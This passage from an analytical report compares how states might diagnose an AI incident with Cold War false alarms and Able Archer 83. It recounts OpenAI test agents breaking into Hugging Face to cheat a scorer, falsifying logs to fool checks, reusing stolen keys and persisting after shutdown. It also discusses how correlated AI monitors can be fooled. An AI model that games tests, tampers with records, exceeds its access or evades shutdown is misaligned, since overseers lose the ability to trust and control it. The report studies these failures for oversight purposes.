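| Reasoning records | Developer | What the agents were trying to do | Agents may be mistaken, or leave things out |
| Network data | Victim, cloud companies | Which computers the attack came through | The owner of a computer may not control what it does |
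| Test configuration | Developer | Whether it was a test, and which safeguards were off | Outsiders cannot easily confirm it |

Logs would normally establish what happened, but in July the agents tried to falsify them. They believed the scorer would read the log of each attempt to check for cheating, so they found a way to make a log show one command while the computer ran another. In one log, an agent seems to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the computer prints "SPOOFTEST". METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 logs, or roughly 7%, and expects that it missed some.

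All the false entries that METR found were small tests of this kind. This is only partly reassuring, because clumsy falsifications are much easier to find than good ones. METR argues that tampering that leaves no trace is far more sophisticated than these crude tests, and that it would have expected to see some attempts in between.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But METR found altered results in the logs that OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report reconciles them. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its remit.

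Technical resets had also wiped parts of the logs, and METR estimates that it had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. When OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator control of the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted or changed messages, but it cannot rule this out.

Investigators therefore need a second record, kept where the agents could not reach it. The stolen credentials came close to providing one. They appeared both in files the agents left behind and in Hugging Face's account of what its attacker had taken, and the two companies made these findings separately.

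### What an agent's reasoning is worth

OpenAI's models write out their reasoning as they work, and the company had kept this text, which is the most direct evidence of motive available. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents may have been this candid only because they did not expect an audience. METR found them eager to alter the record of their actions but not their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not look at it. A model that expected investigators to read its reasoning might describe its actions more favourably. If later models learn from published accounts of the incident that people do read this reasoning, theirs will be less trustworthy.

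Honest reasoning can also be wrong. OpenAI's scorer never checked the logs for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out illegitimately within hours. Their long campaign against the scorer rested on a mistake about how the test worked, and anyone who relied on their reasoning to understand the test would have made the same mistake.

Drawing conclusions from what the agents didn't write is harder still. METR's tools found very little reasoning about hiding from people rather than from automatic checks, but METR says its searches could have missed stronger examples. The tools also found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the others outside the board, and none of them did either.

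### Network data and the test's configuration

Hugging Face had network data from the beginning, and at some point its investigators found the name of an OpenAI server. The name alone would have been weak evidence that OpenAI's models were responsible, since an outsider could have broken into the server and attacked from there. The agents similarly ran part of the attack from the computing environment of a customer of Modal, a cloud company. An investigator who traced the traffic only as far as Modal would have suspected the wrong party. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the customer had left the environment open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

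The test's configuration helps show why the agents behaved as they did and whether they might do so elsewhere. Some tasks were impossible, some agents had enough computing budget to run for days, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its public products. In OpenAI's experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

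If that is right, the incident is weaker evidence of danger from ChatGPT than the headlines suggested. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself and kept some details of how it had trained and used the main model out of METR's report. A government that suspected a deliberate attack would want to see the configuration files and some proof that they belonged to the runs in question.

### How far outsiders could check the developer

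METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had access to about 1,300 logs that included the agents' reasoning, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more time and data than it had first planned.

On the first two visits they worked with about 285 logs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the rest on the third visit, which led them to revise their report significantly. For example, they had thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but then learned that it was the name of an agent.

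There were far too many logs for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face. METR noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but says it cannot rule this out. Ordinary misjudgement was also a problem. One agent in the attack had submitted a hostile change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first AI analyst to review this submission did not make clear that it was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had made it sound too worrying.

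OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that it made some drafting and editing choices partly because the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings. A friendly government would probably accept these assurances, but a rival might not.

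METR agreed not to investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. This is the larger gap, because a government would most want answers to these questions before deciding how dangerous the event was. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that independent investigators should answer questions like these, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

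### What outsiders can see for themselves

Public traces can reveal an incident that its developer has not explained. From May 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web found a way to write on a dormant German-language programming wiki. *The Crowd in the Machine* describes how outside investigators reconstructed the episode from about 17,000 edits, in which agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The edits carried more than 3,700 names, but agents could choose any name, so the names don't give a reliable count of agents. The investigators also could not tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test.

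*Signals in the Noise*, which came out less than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, lists 12 traces that outsiders might look for. It rates each by how feasible it is to observe and how much it would reveal. Conversations that users publish score high on both. Unexpected connections and copies of a system on new servers would reveal a lot but are hard to observe without a regulator's access. Activity too fast or too prolonged for a human is of little use because it is easy to imitate.

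One of the highest-rated traces is a mismatch between ability and aim, such as the skills of a state intelligence service used for something trivial. The Hugging Face attack is an almost perfect example, since the agents broke into a company to pass a test. But the public could see only the skill until OpenAI explained the aim. The study's preferred method is to monitor traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. This may not help with an internal test, because the laboratory's model can run on the laboratory's own systems.

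The study concludes that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most informative records are private. The two OpenAI incidents support this. Outsiders could work out a good deal about the wiki incident because the agents' messages were public. In the Hugging Face case, the message board was inside OpenAI, so outsiders had to wait for someone to tell them about it.

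### What a foreign government could have known in the first week

On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a foreign government relying on public sources could have answered the five diagnostic questions roughly as follows.

| Question | Public evidence on 20 July | Reports of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Yes | Yes |
| What caused it? | An AI agent system with an unknown operator | Two OpenAI models trying to cheat in a test |
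| Is it still going on? | Apparently not | It was over at Hugging Face, but agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| How bad could it become? | Unclear | Still disputed |
| Who must act? | Hugging Face and the police | OpenAI, which could stop the tests |

The government would have been right that AI agents had carried out an intrusion, but probably wrong about the rest. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If it was, there might have been no company to ask. The natural assumption was that a person had sent the agents. A bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), referred to "the attackers"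 on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement.

The most dangerous error could have been thinking the event was over. The incident looked finished because Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Meanwhile, agents running a different internal model had found keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of OpenAI's software store. OpenAI shut down the family of models behind the attack by 23 July, then found another copy running and shut that down on 29 July.

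Better intelligence would have helped only a little. A government with Hugging Face's network records might have noticed the OpenAI server, but it would have needed OpenAI's files to learn that the stolen credentials matched. Governments also could not have used a direct line, such as the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up that September, to explain the incident before 20 July, because nobody knew the explanation yet.

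After OpenAI's announcement, a foreign government could have accepted the company's account and so reached the same reading as everyone else. There was good reason to believe that OpenAI was responsible for the break-in, because companies do not lightly admit to breaking into another company, and Hugging Face's evidence supported the admission. The claim that it was an accident deserved more caution, because it served OpenAI's interests. The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but his company had evidence of the break-in and not of the test. In late July, one of the people behind Hugging Face's later technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but this was also a judgement from the victim's side.

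Even full access would not have settled how much to worry. OpenAI and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had seen much of the same evidence. OpenAI described the incident in its report as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, while Cotra called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

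## Checking whether an alarm is false

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff had a real warning about the agents that would attack Hugging Face, and they let the test continue. The officers who watched for nuclear attack during the Cold War had to worry at least as much about the opposite mistake, acting on a false alarm. Several times their computers showed missiles that did not exist, and the officers had only minutes to work out that the alarm was false.

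### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A computer there, which processed data from satellites watching American missile fields, reported one launch, then four more, and changed its warning from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov recalls in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

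Soviet ground radars could not immediately show whether the alarm was false. The satellites looked for the hot exhaust of missiles taking off, but the radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, put the warning time at up to 15 minutes with radar alone and perhaps 30 with satellites. The radar screens would therefore have been empty for roughly the first 15 minutes whether or not missiles were coming. They did stay empty, but this was good evidence of a false alarm only after that period.

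Petrov's crew could also check the computer's result against the pictures from the satellite's sensors, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The crew tested the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the pictures showed no launches.

Petrov also doubted the alarm because he expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier, and he was suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly. He told headquarters that the alarm was false, although he later put the odds at 50-50. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right.

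A commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues suggest that high clouds above a missile base in Montana could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The satellite viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally reduced the sun's glare, but close to the equinox the sun, the satellite and the base lined up. This explanation is an inference, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently assigning another satellite the next year to watch the same fields from a different angle.

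### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, argues in an essay for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that nobody would have launched missiles on a satellite alarm. He thinks the popular version of the incident, which the BBC follows, is mostly wrong. In that version, Soviet protocol was to retaliate, and Petrov averted a nuclear war by not passing the alarm on. In 2000, Podvig and two co-authors had called the incident "all but disastrous".

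Petrov could not have kept the alarm to himself, because the computer sent it up the chain of command automatically. Officers at three or more higher levels would have assessed it, ending with the General Staff. If they had all believed it, the General Staff would have set up a conference call with the country's leaders. Podvig argues that the leaders would then, at most, have issued a preliminary command. Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime, and the preliminary command opened the channels for sending one. Even then, "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

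An earlier false alarm supports him. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official. Without telling his superiors, he ran the main computer on training data that simulated a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, but officers called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the launch procedure.

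Podvig makes a strong case about what the rules required, but is less convincing about what frightened people would have done. He concedes that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. Chatham House's middle position, that Petrov calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, is probably the most anyone can safely claim for him.

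### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning systems made similar mistakes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, mentions a radar in Greenland that picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and generated a report of a missile attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watched for missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not on board.

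Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter how officers had identified a false alarm. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing, and satellites had not detected any launches. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data without it passing through NORAD's computer, noticed the mismatch in less than a minute. An emergency conference ruled the alarm false in under six minutes.

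NORAD had been testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers incorrectly reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association says that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown had the best access to the records but also the most reason to be reassuring.

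Brown also wrote that the possibility of another such incident "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning. Seven months later, a different problem caused more false alarms. NORAD's computer regularly sent messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 it began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so the command posts read that 2 missiles were coming, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after officers had decided that the warning was false, and it stayed up for hours.

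The sensors again showed nothing unusual. The fault returned on 6 June, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers handled it without calling an emergency conference, although some bomber crews started their engines again. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again.

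In both years, officers established within minutes that there was no attack. Engineers spent much longer investigating the cause and were never completely sure of it.

### Brezhnev's complaint

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message about the November alarm a few days after American newspapers reported it. Vance (1979), the secretary of state, attached the text to his report to Carter on 13 November, although another official record dates its delivery to the 14th. Brezhnev was willing to accept that there had been an error ("Let it be so"), but he considered the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors ruled out completely. He was also alarmed by reports that nobody had told Carter, Brown or any other responsible official about the alarm.

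He seems to have been right about Carter and Brown. According to Brown's memo, the conference that would have included them was never called because officers had already dismissed the alarm. It is less clear whether he was right about everyone else. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was called at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, and then again about 2,200. A third call cancelled the alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to 9 November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates them to 3 June 1980.

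William Odom, the White House aide who made those calls, doubted that Brezhnev's concern was sincere. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, he called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and recommended a sharp reply. NATO was about to decide whether to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and he feared that Moscow would use the incident to turn the public against the missiles. The State Department expressed a similar worry about "unwarranted doubt" in *TNF* (1979), a cable that briefed the NATO allies.

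Yet according to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom himself argued that same autumn against launching missiles on electronic warnings because the warning systems were "just not good enough". He had already been frightened in October by a call from the Pentagon reporting that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

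Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet policy, was more sympathetic to Brezhnev. In a State Department (1979) memo, he asked whether Americans would not also worry if a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. He added that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. His advice came too late to affect the American reply, which a fairly junior official gave to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. In it, the Americans called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that their forces were under "reliable control". The Soviets answered that their concern had been "profound and natural" and that the Americans had turned it into a polemic.

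The two governments agreed that an American computer error had caused a false alarm, but they still disagreed about how dangerous such errors were and who should do something about them. Their agreement also came too late to help on the night, when American officers resolved the alarm with their own sensors. The Soviet Union resolved Petrov's alarm alone too, and Petrov kept quiet about it for ten years. These cases are good evidence that a state can diagnose its own alarm under pressure, but very little evidence that two states could do it together, because neither government asked the other for help.

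### How much to believe one alarm

Some arithmetic helps explain Petrov's doubts. Suppose a monitor checks for a dangerous event, and one check in 10,000 involves a real event. This is the base rate, or how often the event occurs across all checks, whether or not the alarm sounds. The monitor detects 90% of real events and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong.

In a million checks there will be 100 real events, and the monitor will detect 90 of them. There will also be 999,900 checks where nothing is wrong, and these will produce 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

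90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Real events are so rare that more than 99 out of 100 alarms are false, even when the monitor has a fairly low error rate.

Suppose a second, equally good monitor checks each of these alarms, and its errors are independent of the first's. This means that, for real events and non-events alike, the second monitor is equally likely to err whether or not the first one did. The second monitor confirms 81 of the 90 real events but only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. If both monitors flag an event, the chance that it is real is 81/181, or about 45%. If the second monitor finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.09%.

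In the invented case, Country B would act if it judged the probability of danger to be above 10%, and Country A would act if it judged it to be above 40%. Neither country would act after a single alarm, but both would after two independent ones.

The two governments might still disagree if they started with different base rates. Nobody has a reliable base rate for AI agents escaping control, so Country B might reasonably think that such an event occurs in one check out of 1,000. It would then put the chance of a real event at about 8% after one alarm and 89% after two. Two governments can therefore trust the monitors equally and reason correctly, yet one puts the chance at 45% and the other at 89% after the same two alarms.

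Petrov also considered the size of the reported attack. He had been told to expect a much larger attack than five missiles, so a fault seemed more likely. This reasoning would not have helped the Americans in November 1979, when their display showed the kind of mass attack they feared.

### Two monitors with the same fault

The jump from 0.9% to 45% depends on the second monitor's errors being independent of the first's. Suppose instead that the second monitor sometimes repeats the first's result, perhaps because the same fault affects both, and otherwise behaves independently.

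| How often the second monitor repeats the first | Chance that the event is real after two alarms |
|---|---|
| Never | 45% |
| 1% of cases | 29% |
| 10% of cases | 7% |
| 50% of cases | 1.7% |
| Always | 0.9% |

The gain disappears quickly when the monitors share faults. If this happens in even a tenth of cases, two alarms are not enough to persuade Country B, let alone Country A.

In 1979, command posts in three places displayed the same attack, but this was only one alarm because all three displays got it from NORAD's computer. Sensor data that bypassed the computer provided the independent check. In 1983, a Soviet computer reported five launches, all based on data from one satellite looking towards the sun. The pictures that Petrov's crew examined came from the same satellite, but they were still useful because they did not pass through the algorithm that had gone wrong.

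The same reasoning applies to AI monitors, which are models that read the logs of other AI agents and raise an alarm if something looks dangerous. Suppose Country A and Country B buy monitors from different companies, but both companies built theirs on similar models. Both monitors may well mistake the same harmless behaviour for a danger. If both governments then receive an alarm, they may think they have confirmed each other's findings, even though the second alarm adds little evidence to the first.

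To be independent, two monitors would need at least different underlying models, and preferably different evidence. Even two very different monitors could misjudge the same falsified log, so one should read the log and the other a cloud company's network records. Neither should see the other's verdict before reaching its own.

The governments could also measure how independent the monitors are by running both on 10,000 records of activity that they know to be harmless. The first monitor should raise about 100 false alarms. If the second monitor also flags one of those 100 records, the two look independent. If it flags 11 of them, the 10% row of the table applies.

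Such a test would not reveal every shared weakness, because AI agents, unlike clouds seen by a satellite, may try to fool the monitors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool their test's scorer, and a trick that works on one monitor may work on a similar one. Shared weaknesses also make it more likely that both monitors will miss a real event. If two monitors each miss 10% of real events, both will miss 1% of them if their errors are independent, but 10% if the monitors are identical copies.

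Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argued that upgrading Russia's warning system, or exchanging warning data with the United States in real time, would be more likely to raise the risk of an accident than to lower it. One possible reason is that people who trust an alarm are less inclined to check it. Podvig thinks Soviet officers dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was bad.

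### Whether there is time to check

The Soviet leadership could wait because it expected to have enough missiles left to retaliate after an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet estimate that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The Americans had less time. By Gates's account, the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and in November 1979 officers took almost six minutes to rule an alarm false.

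Some AI events leave far more time than this. OpenAI could have paused its test for two weeks to investigate the June alarm. In a fast takeover, though, the agents could copy themselves abroad during an hour spent waiting for a second monitor.

A government can take a limited precaution instead of either waiting or doing something drastic. In the invented case, the loss that a shutdown would avert was 100. After one alarm, the chance of real danger is 0.9%, so the expected loss is 0.9. Any precaution that would avert the loss is worth taking if it does less than 0.9 in harm. Isolating a network for an hour might qualify. The bomber crews who started their engines were taking a similar precaution, since their commanders could easily tell them to stop.

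However, precautions can frighten a rival. In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and set off a chain reaction. One official would not rule it out and could only hope that the Soviets had safeguards as good as the Americans'.

An AI alarm is also harder than a missile alarm for a government to check by itself. The United States could look for Soviet missiles with its own satellites and radars, but Country B would need the laboratory's records, and getting them may depend on the other state's cooperation.

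Waiting does not show whether an AI alarm is false. After 23 minutes, Petrov could be sure the missile alarm was false, because real missiles would have landed by then. But if agents might have left dormant copies in Country B's grid, three weeks without an incident would prove very little. Country B would have to check by reinstalling the controllers' software from clean copies and watching for unexplained connections.

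## Judging a rival's intentions under suspicion

Petrov had to work out whether the missiles on his screen existed. Six weeks later, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83, each side knew that the other's radio traffic and aircraft were real but had to guess their purpose. More sensors would not have helped much in judging that purpose. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack.

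### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise in which headquarters staff practised the decisions and messages that would take NATO from conventional to nuclear war. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* describes the 1983 scenario. After proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen, Soviet troops invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then use chemical weapons in an attack on West Germany. NATO responds with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, and launches an all-out attack when those strikes fail to stop the advance.

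Soviet observers had seen earlier versions of this NATO exercise, but some features were new. A British intelligence report of March 1984, later published by the State Department, says that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving to nuclear war. In earlier years the forces had notionally been at General Alert from the start. In 1983, messages moved them there in stages from normal readiness, so to an eavesdropper the alliance would have sounded as if it were preparing for war. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The wider series of exercises that autumn also included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe.

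According to Miles, the US National Security Council kept President Ronald Reagan, his vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

### What Soviet forces did

*End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989) describes what American eavesdroppers picked up while Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was head of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Regiments had orders to arm one squadron each and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to every regiment. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts took this to mean it was loading real weapons in a combination it had never carried before.

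A second American report, dated 2 December, said that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Jones and colleagues, drawing on a later American review, also list more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, a halt to nearly all other flying from 4 to 10 November, and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

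Some of this has less alarming explanations. Miles points out that both sides routinely raised their readiness during the other's large exercises. Some Soviet missile crews also went on higher alert, but their officers told them it was because of the national holiday on 7 November. Sergei Akhromeev, then deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, later said there had been no general alert.

### A checklist for a surprise attack

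By then, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been looking for signs of a surprise attack for about two years. It called the effort RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad were to collect the signs, and a computer in Moscow would eventually analyze them.

Miles gives examples from the list of signs officers were to watch for: full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, large blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, money moving to Swiss banks, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. Each might plausibly happen in a Western country before a nuclear war, but the list did not show how often these things happened when nobody was planning one.

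A sign is useful only if it is more common before an attack than at other times. Suppose the lights in a defence ministry stay on late on 90% of nights before an attack and on 45% of ordinary nights. Seeing the lights on then doubles the odds of an attack. If the odds were 1 to 10,000, they become 2 to 10,000, which is still hardly worth reporting. Ten independent signs of this strength would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability of an attack to about 9%. But if a single harmless event produced all ten signs, the odds would still only double. Someone ticking off signs on a list can easily mistake ten signs with one cause for ten independent signs.

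Events that posed no threat to the Soviet Union produced such signs in October 1983. According to Ben Macintyre's biography of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, Soviet intelligence noticed tighter security at American bases and a burst of coded messages between Washington and London. The bases had tightened security because of the bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut, and the messages concerned the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

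The KGB's reporting rules made matters worse. Gordievsky recalled that its foreign posts had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it. His own colleagues ignored requests for signs of an attack until Moscow was clearly serious, then sent reports that he later thought might have fed the hysteria. Their superiors, already worried, could then take the reports they had prompted as grounds for more worry.

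How much influence RYaN had in November 1983 is unclear. According to Jones and colleagues, its computer model contained 40,000 weighted factors and calculated that Soviet power would fall to 45% of American power by 1984. Miles considers RYaN a research project that nobody would have trusted with a decision about war. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that "the central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had not been taken, and the KGB settled its final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. Miles is persuasive about the computer, but the KGB had sent preliminary lists of indicators to some foreign posts by February 1983, and the replies could worry people in Moscow even if no computer analyzed them.

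### General Perroots's decision

Perroots read about the alert in East Germany on the morning of 5 November. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the real readiness of American forces, which he had the authority to do. Perroots said there was too little evidence to justify that and advised him to keep watching.

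Perroots later became much less comfortable with this advice. He learned from Gordievsky's debriefings that KGB analysts had expected the West to attack from an alert stage called State Orange. NATO had been simulating State Orange when Minter asked his question, and American bases were practising how to ready aircraft for combat. A real alert would have added armed aircraft to this activity. Perroots wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given" if he had known all this.

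The two governments had no joint diagnosis of the Soviet alert, and Perroots's own may well have been too mild. His advice to hold back was still good under most readings of the alert. If Moscow was only making a show of strength, the Americans lost nothing by ignoring it. If Moscow was frightened, an American alert might have seemed to confirm its fears. Holding back would have been a serious mistake only if the Soviet Union was about to attack. One officer kept the situation from getting worse without any agreement with the other side, which counts against the thesis that states must first agree on the danger.

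Two American intelligence officials who reviewed Perroots's memo noted that he thought he had been right for the wrong reasons. They also reported his concern that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences".

### How the American assessment changed

In May 1984, the American intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate of Soviet behaviour. The State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021) quotes its main conclusion, that Soviet leaders "do not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. The agencies treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda, meant mainly to discredit American policies and stir up peace movements abroad. They acknowledged that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was "somewhat greater than usual", but argued that Moscow would have alerted more than a few air units if it had expected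 an attack. The conclusions of a second estimate, in August, were much the same.

Britain, America's closest ally, was more worried. Jones and colleagues report that the British ambassador took his government's concerns to the State Department, where officials described them sceptically to their superiors. Some Americans suspected that the British wanted Reagan to tone down his rhetoric. The State Department later asked for a version of the estimate to share with NATO allies, and that version left out Able Archer and the Soviet reaction to it.

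Reagan's own view is unclear. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking fear to intimidate him, and that he meant to ignore it either way. But a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended to attack. In June 1984, after reading a CIA memo on Soviet war preparations, he called the events "really scary".

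The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, criticized the estimates in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the government kept secret until 2015. The board took up the subject after Perroots sent it his memo. It believed that the Soviet fear was probably real and that the Americans might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" in 1983.

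Its main complaint was about method. The analysts of 1984 had defended one interpretation and explained away whatever did not fit. The board wanted them to set out every major interpretation and give each two weights, one for how likely it was and one for how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The board did not supply numbers, but with invented ones its three interpretations might look like this:

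| Interpretation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to stop the American military build-up | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Exaggeration for use in a power struggle at home | 0.30 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 0.10 | 100 | 10 |

An analyst who thinks the least likely interpretation is that the rival is really afraid should still warn the president about that possibility first. This is good advice, but it doesn't settle how the president should respond. The KGB could have defended RYaN, its program to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack, in much the same way, since an attack was unlikely but missing one would have been ruinous.

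The board's own evidence was also limited, because it had interviewed more than 75 American and British officials but had no access to Soviet archives. It recognised this and recommended that the government interview officials from the other side while that was still possible.

In 2021 the State Department published Perroots's memo, McFarlane's recollections and the intelligence officials' reply to Perroots. The officials called the Soviet alert "a worrisome episode" but said nothing in the memo changed the earlier strategic judgements. The department's historians concluded that the reasons for the alert remained unclear. In 2025 the State Department reissued the volume without these pages, after courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memo.

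### What the historians disagree about

Nate Jones, who campaigned for the release of the 1990 report, believes the danger was real. He relies mainly on that report, on Gordievsky, who spied for Britain, and on the military alert. The 2021 documents strengthened his case because Gordievsky had known nothing about the alert, so he and American eavesdropping provided separate evidence that something unusual was happening. However, only Gordievsky linked it to fear of a first strike.

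Miles thinks Western records cannot show what people in Moscow believed. He used archives and interviews from the Soviet side and found that East German and Czechoslovak intelligence had described the exercise accurately and calmly. A Soviet general said his colleagues listened to NATO's nuclear communications every hour and expected to recognise a real launch order. Another general, the General Staff's main adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension in 1983 but "never a 'war scare'".

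The historian Mark Kramer makes a related argument from the records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. Its first two meetings after the exercise dealt mostly with domestic matters, whereas it had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Kramer also doubts the most dramatic evidence, a telegram that Gordievsky said he saw on 8 or 9 November. The telegram wrongly reported an alert at American bases and suggested that preparations for a first strike might have begun. Nobody has found a copy, and Kramer thinks Gordievsky misread a passing rumour.

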